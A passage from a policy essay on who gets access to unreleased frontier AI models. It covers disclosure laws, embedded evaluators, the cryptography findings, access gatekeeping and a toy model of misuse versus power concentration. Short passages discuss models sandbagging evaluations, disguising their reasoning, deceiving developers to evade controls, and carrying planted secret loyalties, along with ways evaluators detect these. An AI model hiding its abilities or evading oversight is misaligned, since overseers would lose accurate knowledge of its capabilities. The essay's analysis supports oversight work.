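| Test results | How far ahead the internal models are | Rivals learn which abilities are within reach | The public for most skills, regulators and auditors for weapons and hacking |
| Internal uses | Whether models are doing AI research, security work or political strategy | Rivals learn the company's plans | A summary for the public and legislators, logs for auditors |
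| Computing power | Which projects and teams get the most | Rivals learn how the company trains its models | Totals for the public, details for regulators and auditors |
| Behavior rules | Whom a model should obey and what it should refuse | Users look for gaps in the rules | The public |
| Incidents | What has already gone wrong | Criminals learn of a flaw that nobody has fixed | Regulators at once, the public after the fix |

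Davidson and colleagues recommend defending against coups through openness about capabilities, behavior rules and the use of computing power. Computing power is hard to hide. An executive who plots with an unmonitored copy of a model can delete the conversations, but if the project uses a tenth of the company's chips, someone has to account for them.

Stix and colleagues propose a narrower approach called targeted transparency. Before its own staff started using a model, a developer would write a system card (the document that usually accompanies a release, describing a model's abilities and risks) and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. One team would supervise internal use, a board would oversee decisions about it, and staff would get different levels of access according to need. Stix and colleagues borrowed from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals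 and pesticides, which also restrict who may handle something before anyone sells it. They suggest that governments could offer developers energy and better security in return for the information.

Disclosing capabilities only to government agencies works well against a reckless company, but badly if the person abusing the model runs the government. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues want legislators and independent auditors informed too.

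### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most explicit about internal use. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows SB 53 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice.

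| Law | Duties that don't depend on release | Duties triggered by release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use. Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. | Publish a report on each new model by the time outsiders can use it |
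| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or will clearly do so. Under the code, assess risks and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. | Under the code, give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it goes on sale |

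None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public what a particular unreleased model can do. California's quarterly summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The AI Act's main duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so most of them may not apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

California also defines a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in to another company's systems by an unreleased model might not meet the definition if no one was hurt.

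Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts in 2025 and found that most used "deploy" loosely enough to include internal use. SB 53 rules out that reading because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate clauses.

Federal oversight is harder to describe, partly because the White House has not published its own framework. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, some officials already know a good deal about internal models, but legislators and the public don't benefit unless those officials share what they know.

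### Why a developer's own report may mislead

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also saw a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it conceded that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

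The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the judgment was, which a legislator would have wanted to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An honest developer can also be wrong about what its model can do. If testers give the model poor tools or too little time, it will score below its real ability. A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognized the test and had a reason to look weak. Evaluators can look for this by comparing the model's test scores with its everyday work for the company. They can also train it briefly on correct answers, because a model that is hiding a skill should need fewer examples to display it than one learning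 it from scratch. Reading the model's reasoning helps too, unless the model has learned to disguise it, as Mills's sources said some have.

All of these checks require access to the internal model, which an evaluator can't get without the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek's models that METR ran without the company's involvement, but DeepSeek publishes its weights.

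OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes these tests as evaluations before deployment, so they are tied to a planned release. But for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, whether or not they planned to release those models.

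The process was still awkward, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence by someone who helped run the process. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk of AI acting against its developer's wishes. It couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", but it could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read. All four companies said theirs did not. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss them. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner, without seeing the blueprints, whether any doors might be unlocked.

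### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working among the staff, where they can notice things they wouldn't have known to ask about. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

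METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's own conclusions depend on it. That right mattered within three weeks, when METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

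METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The conclusion is public, but a reader who doubts the estimate can't rework it from the published evidence.

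OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. If an assessor finds that a company is about to do something dangerous, a delay could matter as much as a redaction.

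A month before Anthropic announced the METR team's access, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

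Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges is right that this makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't end its supervision by withdrawing an invitation. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models. Still, METR announced that its host had redacted most of the key evidence and might have crossed its own warning line, which an evaluator under the host's control probably wouldn't have done. METR's disclosures seem useful, but it has no power to stop the companies.

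### Warning without the means to respond

Some people would replace wider access entirely with disclosure. For that to work, the warning has to be accurate, arrive in time, and reach somebody who believes it and can act on it. If each of those four conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met, the warning leads to action only 41% of the time.

Time may be the scarcest of them. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later. In Nardo's projections, the speedup insiders get from AI rises from 84x to 1,700x in the three months to May 2029, so a quarterly summary could be badly out of date by the time an official read it. Continuous access for embedded evaluators would help only if they could raise the alarm without first negotiating publication.

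Whether disclosure helps its recipient act depends on the threat. If a legislature hears that a developer is secretly designing weapons, it can hold hearings, cut off money or send inspectors without having a weapons-design model of its own. Disclosure may be worth more than access in this case. But a hospital that learns only that some unreleased model can break into hospital computer systems has learned almost nothing it can use. It needs the model, or a list of the flaws the model found. Similarly, an opposition party that learns the president is getting advice from a highly capable model still has no access to comparable advice.

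Disclosure also helps competitors. A developer that learns a rival has solved a problem knows a solution exists, and can stop spending money on approaches that the announcement rules out. METR acknowledged in 2025 that transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security, and that keeping a model's abilities secret protects it to some degree. It compared responsible disclosure to how security researchers initially keep a software flaw quiet.

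### The cryptography findings

A case in cryptography tested this in December 2026. Encryption protects messages and payments using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a faster way to solve one of them could expose everything that depends on it. Newer "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics.

Anthropic published its findings when the stakes were low. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

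The later findings did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

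This limited disclosure worked fairly well as a warning to defenders. On 2 December the NSA called for the move to post-quantum methods to speed up immediately, and eight large technology companies backed it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Defenders didn't need access to the unreleased models to do this, because the US standards agency NIST had already published replacements that don't share the weaknesses. If the models had broken something with no replacement, the same announcement would have frightened people without giving them anything to install. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

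The announcement may also have helped attackers. In an example with invented numbers, a foreign intelligence agency thinks there is a 10% chance that AI can find such a weakness. A search would cost $1 billion, would succeed half the time if the weakness exists, and would be worth $5 billion if it succeeded. Before the announcement, the search has an expected value of $250 million and isn't worth the cost. Once two companies confirm that the weakness is real, the expected value rises to $2.5 billion, and the agency should start looking. It also knows to look in the older mathematics rather than the post-quantum standards.

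How much harm this does depends on how soon the agency would have found the weakness anyway. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. If rivals are only months behind, an announcement speeds them up by months at most, and defenders get the same time to prepare. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared instead that China could steal the work. Keeping quiet would not prevent theft, though it might give spies less reason to try.

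Partial disclosure also causes confusion, because outsiders can't judge a finding they can't see. In November, Anthropic privately shared with several cryptographers a second, unrelated result about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Rumors spread before publication. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) found it ironic that a new expert group, set up to assess such findings calmly, fed the speculation by launching its website. When Anthropic published the result on 30 November, the group found no practical threat to deployed standards. Two days later, the NSA issued its warning about the other findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged, security stocks soared, and even specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

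The handling of the lattice result seems the better example to follow. Independent experts saw the mathematics before the public and could then say with some authority what it meant. For the more dangerous findings, the public has had to rely on the companies and the government.

In *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story from 7 December carried by the Jerusalem Post, unnamed sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for itself at any significant finding. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. VandeHei was less sure that all three had, and the companies' joint statement announced no pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to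 decide "who sees what when" in this field.

Telling the NSA first would be a form of disclosure, but the NSA is also the country's main code-breaking agency. It could use a weakness for spying while everyone else still trusted the broken cryptographic method. Telling only one powerful recipient prevents proliferation but can give that recipient a new form of exclusive access, even though it never uses the model. Telling independent cryptographers and a legislative committee as well would make a long silence harder to keep, but more people could leak the information.

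### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project would go much further. Its AI 2040 plan, also called Plan A, is a proposed agreement between the US and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, and it depends on what its creators call total research transparency. As Planned Obsolescence explains it, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, such as training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. Customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay private, as would the weights, which even the researchers couldn't see directly.

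This would remove most of the problems with METR's questionnaires. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess which facts would turn out to matter, and could discuss them with anyone from the first day. Rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on the reasoning their models write down, since this could teach a model to hide its thoughts. It is hard to say how much is too much, but if everyone could watch the training, researchers at rival companies could object as soon as somebody broke the spirit of the rule. Planting a secret loyalty in a model would also be much harder with so many experts watching.

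The essay's author, who works at METR, likes the idea but doubts it will happen. The most powerful companies in the world would have to give up very valuable trade secrets, and the US would have to give up much of its lead over China. Plan A accepts this loss in exchange for an agreement that lets both countries slow down. Without such an agreement, an American company that published its training methods would give them to every competitor with enough chips to use them, including those that published nothing in return. The plan also regulates computing power, which is probably necessary because once methods are public, a lack of chips is the main thing that keeps others from developing similar models.

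Findings like those in cryptography are a hard case for the plan. If everyone can see whatever a researcher sees, everyone learns of a broken cipher on the day a model breaks it, before anyone can replace it. The exception for sensitive information could cover this, but then someone has to decide what is sensitive, and companies already use that word to justify their redactions. A rule based on what human researchers can see would also reveal less and less as AI took over the research, unless it covered the work of AI agents too.

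Total research transparency also involves more than disclosure. A person who can run any experiment on a frontier model, including further training, has more access than any Fable customer and could try to train away the model's refusals. Poorer groups would also need somebody to pay for the computing power before they could make much use of the right to run experiments. The essay's author expects the world to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditing, and wants to push hard for more embedded evaluators.

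## Who decides which organizations get early access

Under vetted access, someone has to choose the recipients, and being chosen can be worth a lot of money. Suppose two security firms compete to protect a chain of hospitals, and only one can use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That firm will probably find more flaws, and it can advertise the fact. By June 2026, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the model, according to Axios.

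A developer that decides who gets early access can favor companies that already buy its products. It can turn away a rival or a researcher who has criticized it, attach conditions to the model's use, and later cut off a company that has come to depend on it. It may never need to threaten anyone, because companies hoping for early access to the next model already have a reason not to annoy it. No one can measure how much criticism is withheld for this reason.

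Developers are known to have cut off rivals and attached conditions to access. The fear that they will punish critics is reasonable because they have the power to do so, but it isn't based on any well-documented case.

### Two rivals that lost Claude

Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, lost most of its direct access to two Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. TechCrunch quoted Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

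In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaking a ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice and that it still let Anthropic use its models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for safety tests and comparisons.

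The stated reason for cutting off OpenAI was an alleged breach of contract, while for Windsurf it was largely who might soon own the company. Both companies could turn to other models of similar quality, and Windsurf steered its users toward Google's Gemini. A company that lost the only model able to find certain flaws would have no substitute, so the same five days' notice could do much more damage.

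### Project Glasswing's members

Anthropic named eleven outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Anthropic said it chose these organizations because their systems are important and make up a very large share of what attackers around the world could target.

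Anthropic used a similar criterion in June, when it chose about 150 more organizations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

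Published counts of the membership range from about 50 to about 200, mostly because they refer to different dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations |
| 2 June | About 200, once Anthropic had added about 150 |
| 12 June | Nobody had Mythos 5, but the government's order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again |
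| 6 October | Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into its new Specialized Access tier |

Anthropic added 150 organizations in June, according to its own posts. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) instead gives 150 as the total, describing a group that grew from 20 to 150, but Anthropic's posts are the better source.

Most safety researchers, university laboratories and small security firms did not meet the criterion, because few of them maintain critical software. Anthropic promised in June to give priority to safety testers in later expansions, which suggests that few had access by then. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate program. The named partners included Google, a direct competitor, but not OpenAI, so Anthropic did not exclude all its rivals.

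The first list also contained several of Anthropic's business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic has deals for computing power with Amazon, Google and Nvidia. These companies write software that most of the world uses, so a neutral judge would probably have picked them too. But outsiders can't tell favoritism from a fair choice when Anthropic applies the criterion in private and most members are anonymous.

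Anthropic's conditions raise a similar problem. Under the rules it introduced in October, a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to customers, and it can't yet sell a product that lets customers write their own prompts. Anthropic has a good reason for these limits, since a customer could be a criminal. But Anthropic also sells its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, so it is writing rules for its competitors.

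### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began by arguing instead that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as CyberScoop reported when the company launched Daybreak in May.

OpenAI still decides who gets access. Security firms that want to build on the models fill in a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. In August OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the partnerships are meant to put the models into products that defenders already use.

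A small hospital can benefit from this arrangement by buying a product from one of the 16 vendors, without applying to anyone. But the arrangement gives those vendors an advantage over their competitors, and it does not help a company that has quarreled with all of them.

High prices can exclude people as effectively as refusing them access. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The subsidies should bring in defenders who couldn't otherwise pay, but OpenAI has to choose who receives them.

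### How the US government entered the choice

The government was first interested in Mythos as a user. In April 2026 agencies were clamoring for the model and the NSA already had it, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

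Late that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organizations. The DeepLearning.AI article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes the opposition to national security concerns and to doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. In June Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, so officials had presumably softened their opposition by then.

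President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials a formal role in the choice. A developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", let officials use it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and then work with them to select "trusted partners" for early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) found it notable that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the fear that companies would need to support the administration to get early access.

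Ten days later, on 12 June, the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with an export-control directive that covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security industry.

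On 26 June more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, and the controls ended four days later. Not every Glasswing member regained access when the controls ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other domestic and foreign partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic would give officials future models to test before release.

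OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request to limit early access. Wingrove and Metz reported that, on the day the government cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners whom officials had approved. According to the Miami Herald, officials approved customers one at a time. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. The general release followed on 9 July.

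The White House launched Gold Eagle in mid-July as a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) presented this as a new step toward controlling releases. One source said Gold Eagle would approve the companies that got access.

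At the start of August, the White House finished the framework the June order had called for and decided not to publish it. Officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on it on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said it doesn't clearly define either term. Several officials conduct the review together. The public doesn't know how they choose trusted partners.

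Nolan also highlighted a provision that would require the developer to keep the model in a secure environment, log every use and limit its own employees' access during the 30-day review. If companies follow it, the provision would narrow the gap in access between staff and outsiders during that period.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the secrecy of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House had still not released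 it a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trusted-partner status may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

### Is it voluntary?

The White House denies that it controls access. An official said that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official added in a statement carried by Quartz. CNBC's sources, however, said the government decides who gets the models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* called this gap between the official position and practice the real story.

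Both accounts could be accurate. The June order does not oblige a developer to submit its list of partners. But a request carries a good deal of weight when the official making it can remove a product from the market in an evening, and companies know this happened to Anthropic. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then forced the company to withdraw it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

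The evidence for a general approval power is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because The Next Web and Quartz both relied on CNBC, which relied on two unnamed people. The best-documented uses of government power over access are the June directive and the GPT-5.6 list, both of which lasted only a few weeks.

By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were again taking applications themselves. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access applications, its lowest tier, leaves US officials little time to approve each applicant. But Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, with the US government. Officials therefore help choose who may use the least restricted hacking tools, but apparently have much less say over the lower tiers. They may have more influence before release, given VandeHei's report that they have rejected some models, but it isn't publicly known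 whether they also approve the partners who try new models first.

### What changes when the chooser is a government

A developer controls access only to its own models, so a security firm that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. If the US government drew up one list for every American developer, a firm it refused would have no comparable American model to turn to. The government could also enforce the list with criminal law and export controls, while a company can only close an account.

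Governments know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may have evidence that an applicant is a front for foreign spies, and it may know which power stations an enemy is trying to break into. A developer couldn't learn either from an applicant's business registration and list of certificates. Officials also have less reason than a developer to favor the developer's biggest customers.

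Governments have other motives, though. An administration might prefer companies that support it, or use access to bargain with allies. It may also want the model for itself, as in April, when the White House worried about having enough computing power for the government. The NSA might want some software flaws left unfixed so it can use them for spying, as it might with weaknesses in cryptography.

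Foreign organizations are in a weaker position when a government decides who gets early access. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. The people who run a water company in another country can't vote for the US officials who decide whether it can use the model to protect itself. Axios reported in August that US allies outside the process were guessing how the new framework would work (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

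Public officials usually answer to more people than executives do. Voters can remove them, legislators can question them, and courts can overturn their decisions, whereas a company is mostly free to choose its customers. These checks work badly in secret, because people can't easily challenge a list they haven't seen or a threshold that officials have classified. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI for this reason. The administration had been moving away from civilian oversight. In June it issued a directive that curbed CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

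Who chooses the organizations matters most for the risk of a coup. A head of state whose own officials write the list can leave out the legislators, auditors and rival institutions that Davidson and colleagues would include, without breaking any rule. The 26 June approval covered companies and federal agencies, which made sense for protecting infrastructure but did nothing to help anyone check the executive branch. Letting the developer choose has the same problem, since its leaders would be picking the people meant to watch them.

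Neither kind of gatekeeper controls foreign models. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow America's rules.

### Limits on a gatekeeper's discretion

Published criteria make it harder to refuse someone for a bad reason. Under Anthropic's October rules, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can get the middle tier, Red Team Access, if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. But a criminal group could read the list and build a shell company to match it, so the gatekeeper still needs to keep some checks secret. Checking evidence also takes time. Anthropic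 aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer.

The government has a stronger case for classifying its tests of models than for hiding how it chooses partners. Publishing the tests could reveal to an enemy which model capabilities officials consider most dangerous. Stating that partners must run critical infrastructure, meet certain security standards and have no foreign military owner would reveal very little.

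Applicants who are refused also need to know why. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document, but it doesn't promise to explain a refusal or let anyone outside the company review it. A spy could learn from a full explanation which warning signs to hide. The gatekeeper could instead tell the applicant whether the problem was identity, security or purpose, and give the details to an independent reviewer with a security clearance. This would take little time in ordinary cases, because somebody has to record the reason anyway.

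Appeals are slower, and delay does more harm when an advantage is temporary. If a model is six months ahead of what anyone can download, a two-month appeal uses up a third of the period in which access is most useful. Withdrawals need a different procedure from refusals. A developer that discovers a thief in an account should be able to suspend access immediately, without waiting for a hearing. An outside reviewer could then have a week to confirm the suspension or end it. Under such a rule, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would soon have had to show its evidence to the reviewer.

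Having several gatekeepers helps or hurts depending on how their decisions combine. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each gatekeeper wrongly refuses 30% of deserving critics and wrongly admits 5% of dangerous applicants, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who has to approve | Deserving critic gets in | Dangerous applicant gets in |
|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two gatekeepers | 91% | 9.8% |
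| Both of two gatekeepers | 49% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three gatekeepers | 78% | 0.7% |

Separate programs at Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the second row, since an applicant needs only one of them. Specialized Access resembles the third if Anthropic and the government can each block an application. Requiring both approvals protects well against criminals but shuts out half the critics in this example. A two-out-of-three vote handles both groups better than a single gatekeeper, though it takes at least as long as the second-fastest review. The advantage shrinks if the gatekeepers share a prejudice. For example, a panel appointed by a developer and the government would be little help to a researcher who has embarrassed both.

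Gatekeepers could reserve places in early-access programs for critics and safety researchers. Adding a few such groups would barely enlarge the programs, but some couldn't afford the managed devices and background checks that Anthropic requires. Letting them work only on the developer's own systems would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also let the developer monitor its critics' work.

Someone other than the developer or the executive branch would have to fill these places, because those two would choose the friendliest critics. A scientific academy could do it, or the program could choose by lottery among everyone who passes a security check. A lottery would sometimes pass over the best researcher, but nobody could use it to reward an ally. The developer and the government could keep a veto on security grounds if they had to justify each use to the outside reviewer. In April, Anthropic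 suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. It didn't propose that this body choose the recipients, but the body would be an obvious candidate for that role.

A developer can adopt most of these limits on its own and drop them just as easily. They would bind a government only if a legislature wrote them into law and a court could see the classified evidence. Passing such a law could take longer than any current model stays ahead of its competitors, so the law would mainly protect people who apply for access to later models.

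## Weighing misuse against concentration

Reserving a place for a critic among a model's holders makes it harder for the developer's insiders to abuse the model, but it also adds another holder who could misuse it or let someone steal it. The best number of holders depends on how risky each one is, how well they check one another and how bad each kind of harm would be.

### A toy model

All the numbers here are invented. A developer shares a dangerous model so that n independent holders have it, counting the developer itself. The expected loss is:

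M[1 − (1 − q)^n] + C·s·r^(n−1)

The part before the plus sign is the risk of misuse. Each holder has a chance q of causing a serious incident, the bracket gives the chance of at least one incident among n holders, and M is the harm an incident would do. The part after it is the risk from concentrated power. A sole holder has a chance s of seizing power, which would do harm C, and each added holder multiplies that chance by r. If r is 0.5, a second holder halves the chance and a third halves it again.

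The table sets M and C to 1, s to 2% and r to 0.5, and gives the loss as a percentage of one catastrophe.

| Holders | Expected loss if q is 0.1% | Expected loss if q is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10% | 2.01% |
| 2 | 1.20% | 1.02% |
| 5 | 0.62% | 0.17% |
| 8 | 0.81% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 4.88% | 0.50% |

With the riskier holders, the loss is lowest when there are five. The fifth holder cuts the power risk by about 0.13 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of misuse risk, so it is just worth adding. A sixth would add the same misuse risk but cut the power risk by only 0.06 points.

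If holders are ten times safer, the best number rises only to eight, because each new holder halves the remaining power risk, which soon becomes small. But the lowest possible loss falls from 0.62% to 0.10%, so making holders safer reduces the loss much more than finding exactly the right number of them. The number matters most at the extremes. Fifty of the riskier holders are more than twice as dangerous as one, while fifty of the safer holders are a quarter as dangerous as one.

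In this model, public release can also be safer than a sole holder if safeguards make q, each user's chance of causing a catastrophe, small enough. Suppose 100 million users each have a q of 1 in 10 billion, and insiders no longer have a chance of seizing power. The loss is then about 1%, half that of a sole holder. If q is 1 in a billion, the loss is about 9.5%, and a sole holder is much safer.

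### What breaks the model

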